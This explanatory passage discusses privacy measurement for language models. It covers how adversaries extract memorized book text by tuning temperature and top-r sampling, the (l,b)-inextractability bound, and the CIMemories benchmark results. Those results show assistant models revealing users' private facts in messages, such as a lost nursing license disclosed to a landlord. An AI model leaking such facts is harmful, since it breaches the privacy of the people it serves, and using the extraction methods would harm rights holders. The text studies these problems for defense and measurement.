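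By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an adversary with 100,000 attempts per stretch could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book verbatim. Some of the remaining stretches have probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand queries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

The right measure depends on the complaint. An author who claims that a model memorized a book needs to compare the book's probability with that of other text, because a high probability could have a cause other than memorization. An operator who has to keep a text out of the model's answers needs to know p₁, whatever the cause.

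### Counting the queries an adversary needs

Liu and colleagues define (l, b)-inextractability to measure extraction directly. A service satisfies it if every adversary needs an average of at least 2ᵇ queries to get any protected passage of l or more tokens. The idea comes from cryptography, where breaking a scheme with "128 bits of security" takes about 2¹²⁸ units of work.

If the best possible query gets a passage with probability p, the average number of queries needed to get it is 1/p, so b = log₂(1/p). A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a b of 10. The b for the whole service is the lowest b of any passage, so it is 0 if the model always recites even one passage.

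The probability depends on sampling settings such as the temperature, which many services let users change. Liu and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that holds for all of these settings. If the next token of the passage is the model's r-th most likely candidate, then r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely at any temperature, so its probability is at most 1/r. An adversary can get close to 1/r by restricting the draw to the top r candidates and raising the temperature until they are almost equally likely. Multiplying these bounds over all the tokens gives an upper bound on the probability of the whole passage.

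For example, suppose a passage has three tokens, which rank first, second and fourth among the model's candidates. The limit is 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3 and the adversary needs at least eight queries on average. If the tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 5% at the ordinary settings, the passage appears in 0.7% of responses, and getting it takes about 143 queries on average. The eight-query estimate is lower because Liu and colleagues deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that the adversary picks the best settings separately for each token, which would require knowing the ranks in advance.

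They used the estimate to test protections for Llama 3.1 8B on passages from books. For the original model, 20% of passages were extractable at b = 32, or about 4.3 billion queries. The share fell to 0.4% for a version that other developers had trained to follow instructions and then to avoid reciting its training data. Also limiting users' access to the token probabilities reduced the share to 0.03%.

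These are only estimates. The definition covers every adversary, but the calculation assumes that the adversary prompts the model with the text before the passage. Liu and colleagues found no better prompt in their experiments, but they have not proved that none exists.

The definition also has to exclude adversaries that paste the passage into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues tried this with a version of OLMo 2, the model exactly repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of passages that were not in its training data.

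The value of b applies to one chosen passage, and an adversary that will accept any protected passage has an easier task. With a million passages, each with a b of 32, the average number of queries needed could fall from 4.3 billion to about 4,300.

The measure also covers only exact wording, so a model that paraphrases a patient's medical record could still get a high score. Liu and colleagues extend it to near matches by assuming that similar texts have similar probabilities.

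*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overrated the danger of models repeating their pretraining data word for word. Developers train on very large, mostly public datasets and usually pass over them only a few times, so the model has little opportunity to memorize a rare text. The private information that people give an assistant while using it is different, because the assistant needs it to do what they ask.

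### When an answer should depend on the secret

A high advantage can be harmless, or even desirable. Suppose the email assistant's user applies for a loan and the bank asks about past bankruptcies. An honest answer gives the bank an advantage close to 1, as it should. If the assistant included the same answer in a reply to the landlord about viewing a flat, it would violate the user's privacy. The advantage is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on who reads the reply or why.

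In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Zimmer (2005) describes two kinds of norms in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, so a doctor may ask about a patient's physical condition but not about their salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next, so the doctor may not pass it to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as long-standing examples of the same idea.

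To judge a flow of information, we need to know whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this theory. It has ten fictional users, each with about 147 personal facts and 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model receives all of a user's facts and writes a message to the recipient named in the task.

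For each task, GPT-5 labelled every fact as either necessary for the message or something to leave out. It did this ten times in each of three roles, as people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only if the answers were unanimous. The average task had about seven facts to share and 84 to withhold.

The benchmark's violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them, with five attempts at each task. Its completeness score is the average share of the necessary facts that the model includes. Both are needed because a model could avoid all violations by outputting nothing, or get full completeness by revealing every fact.

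| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message to a landlord about a lease revealed that the user had lost their nursing license and gave the date of the suspension. Another, to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus.

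The violation score counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once, so the score rises with the number of tasks and attempts. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, it reached 25.1%. That figure doesn't mean that a typical message reveals a quarter of the facts it should withhold.

Models often identified the relevant area of a user's life but not the relevant details. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Stricter privacy instructions reduced violations but also made the messages less complete. In a test with Qwen3 30B, letting the model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

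The labels are the weakest part of the benchmark. They record GPT-5's view of social norms, and GPT-5 is also one of the models under test, so its score may be higher because it is graded against its own judgments. Discarding the disputed cases makes the remaining labels more credible, but it also removes the cases where discretion is hardest.

### What a reader of the text would miss

We can use contextual integrity to decide which flows are wrong, but we still have to detect them. In *CIMemories*, DeepSeek-R1 reads each message and counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it explicitly and in full. Suppose the email assistant writes to the landlord, "I would rather pay six months in advance than go through a credit check." The message doesn't mention a bankruptcy, so DeepSeek-R1 would find no violation. If the assistant writes such sentences more often when the profile records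 a bankruptcy, the guessing game would detect the difference.

Fairoze and colleagues found such influence in their memory test, which used facts from these profiles. An experimenter could use the benchmark's labels to limit the game to facts that the recipient shouldn't learn.

An assistant may still need to use a fact it shouldn't share. If the user sees a therapist on Tuesdays at three, the assistant should offer the landlord a different time without saying why. The second context should therefore list a dentist's appointment at that time, much as Sternak and colleagues replaced a secret with a plausible fake.
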